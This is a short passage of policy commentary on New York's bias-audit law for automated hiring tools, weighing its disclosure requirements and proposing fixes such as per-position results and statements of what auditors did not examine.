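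The New York law seems better than no law, mainly because it requires numbers and not just a verdict. The false comfort it gives comes largely from how companies and auditors describe those numbers. A legislature could keep the numbers and limit misleading claims about them by requiring results for each employer and position, a range that allows for missing data, and a plain statement of what the auditor didn't examine. Even then, Wright and colleagues point out, nobody could tell whether hiring discrimination had risen or fallen from disclosures that are in effect voluntary. The city would also need figures from the employers that posted nothing.
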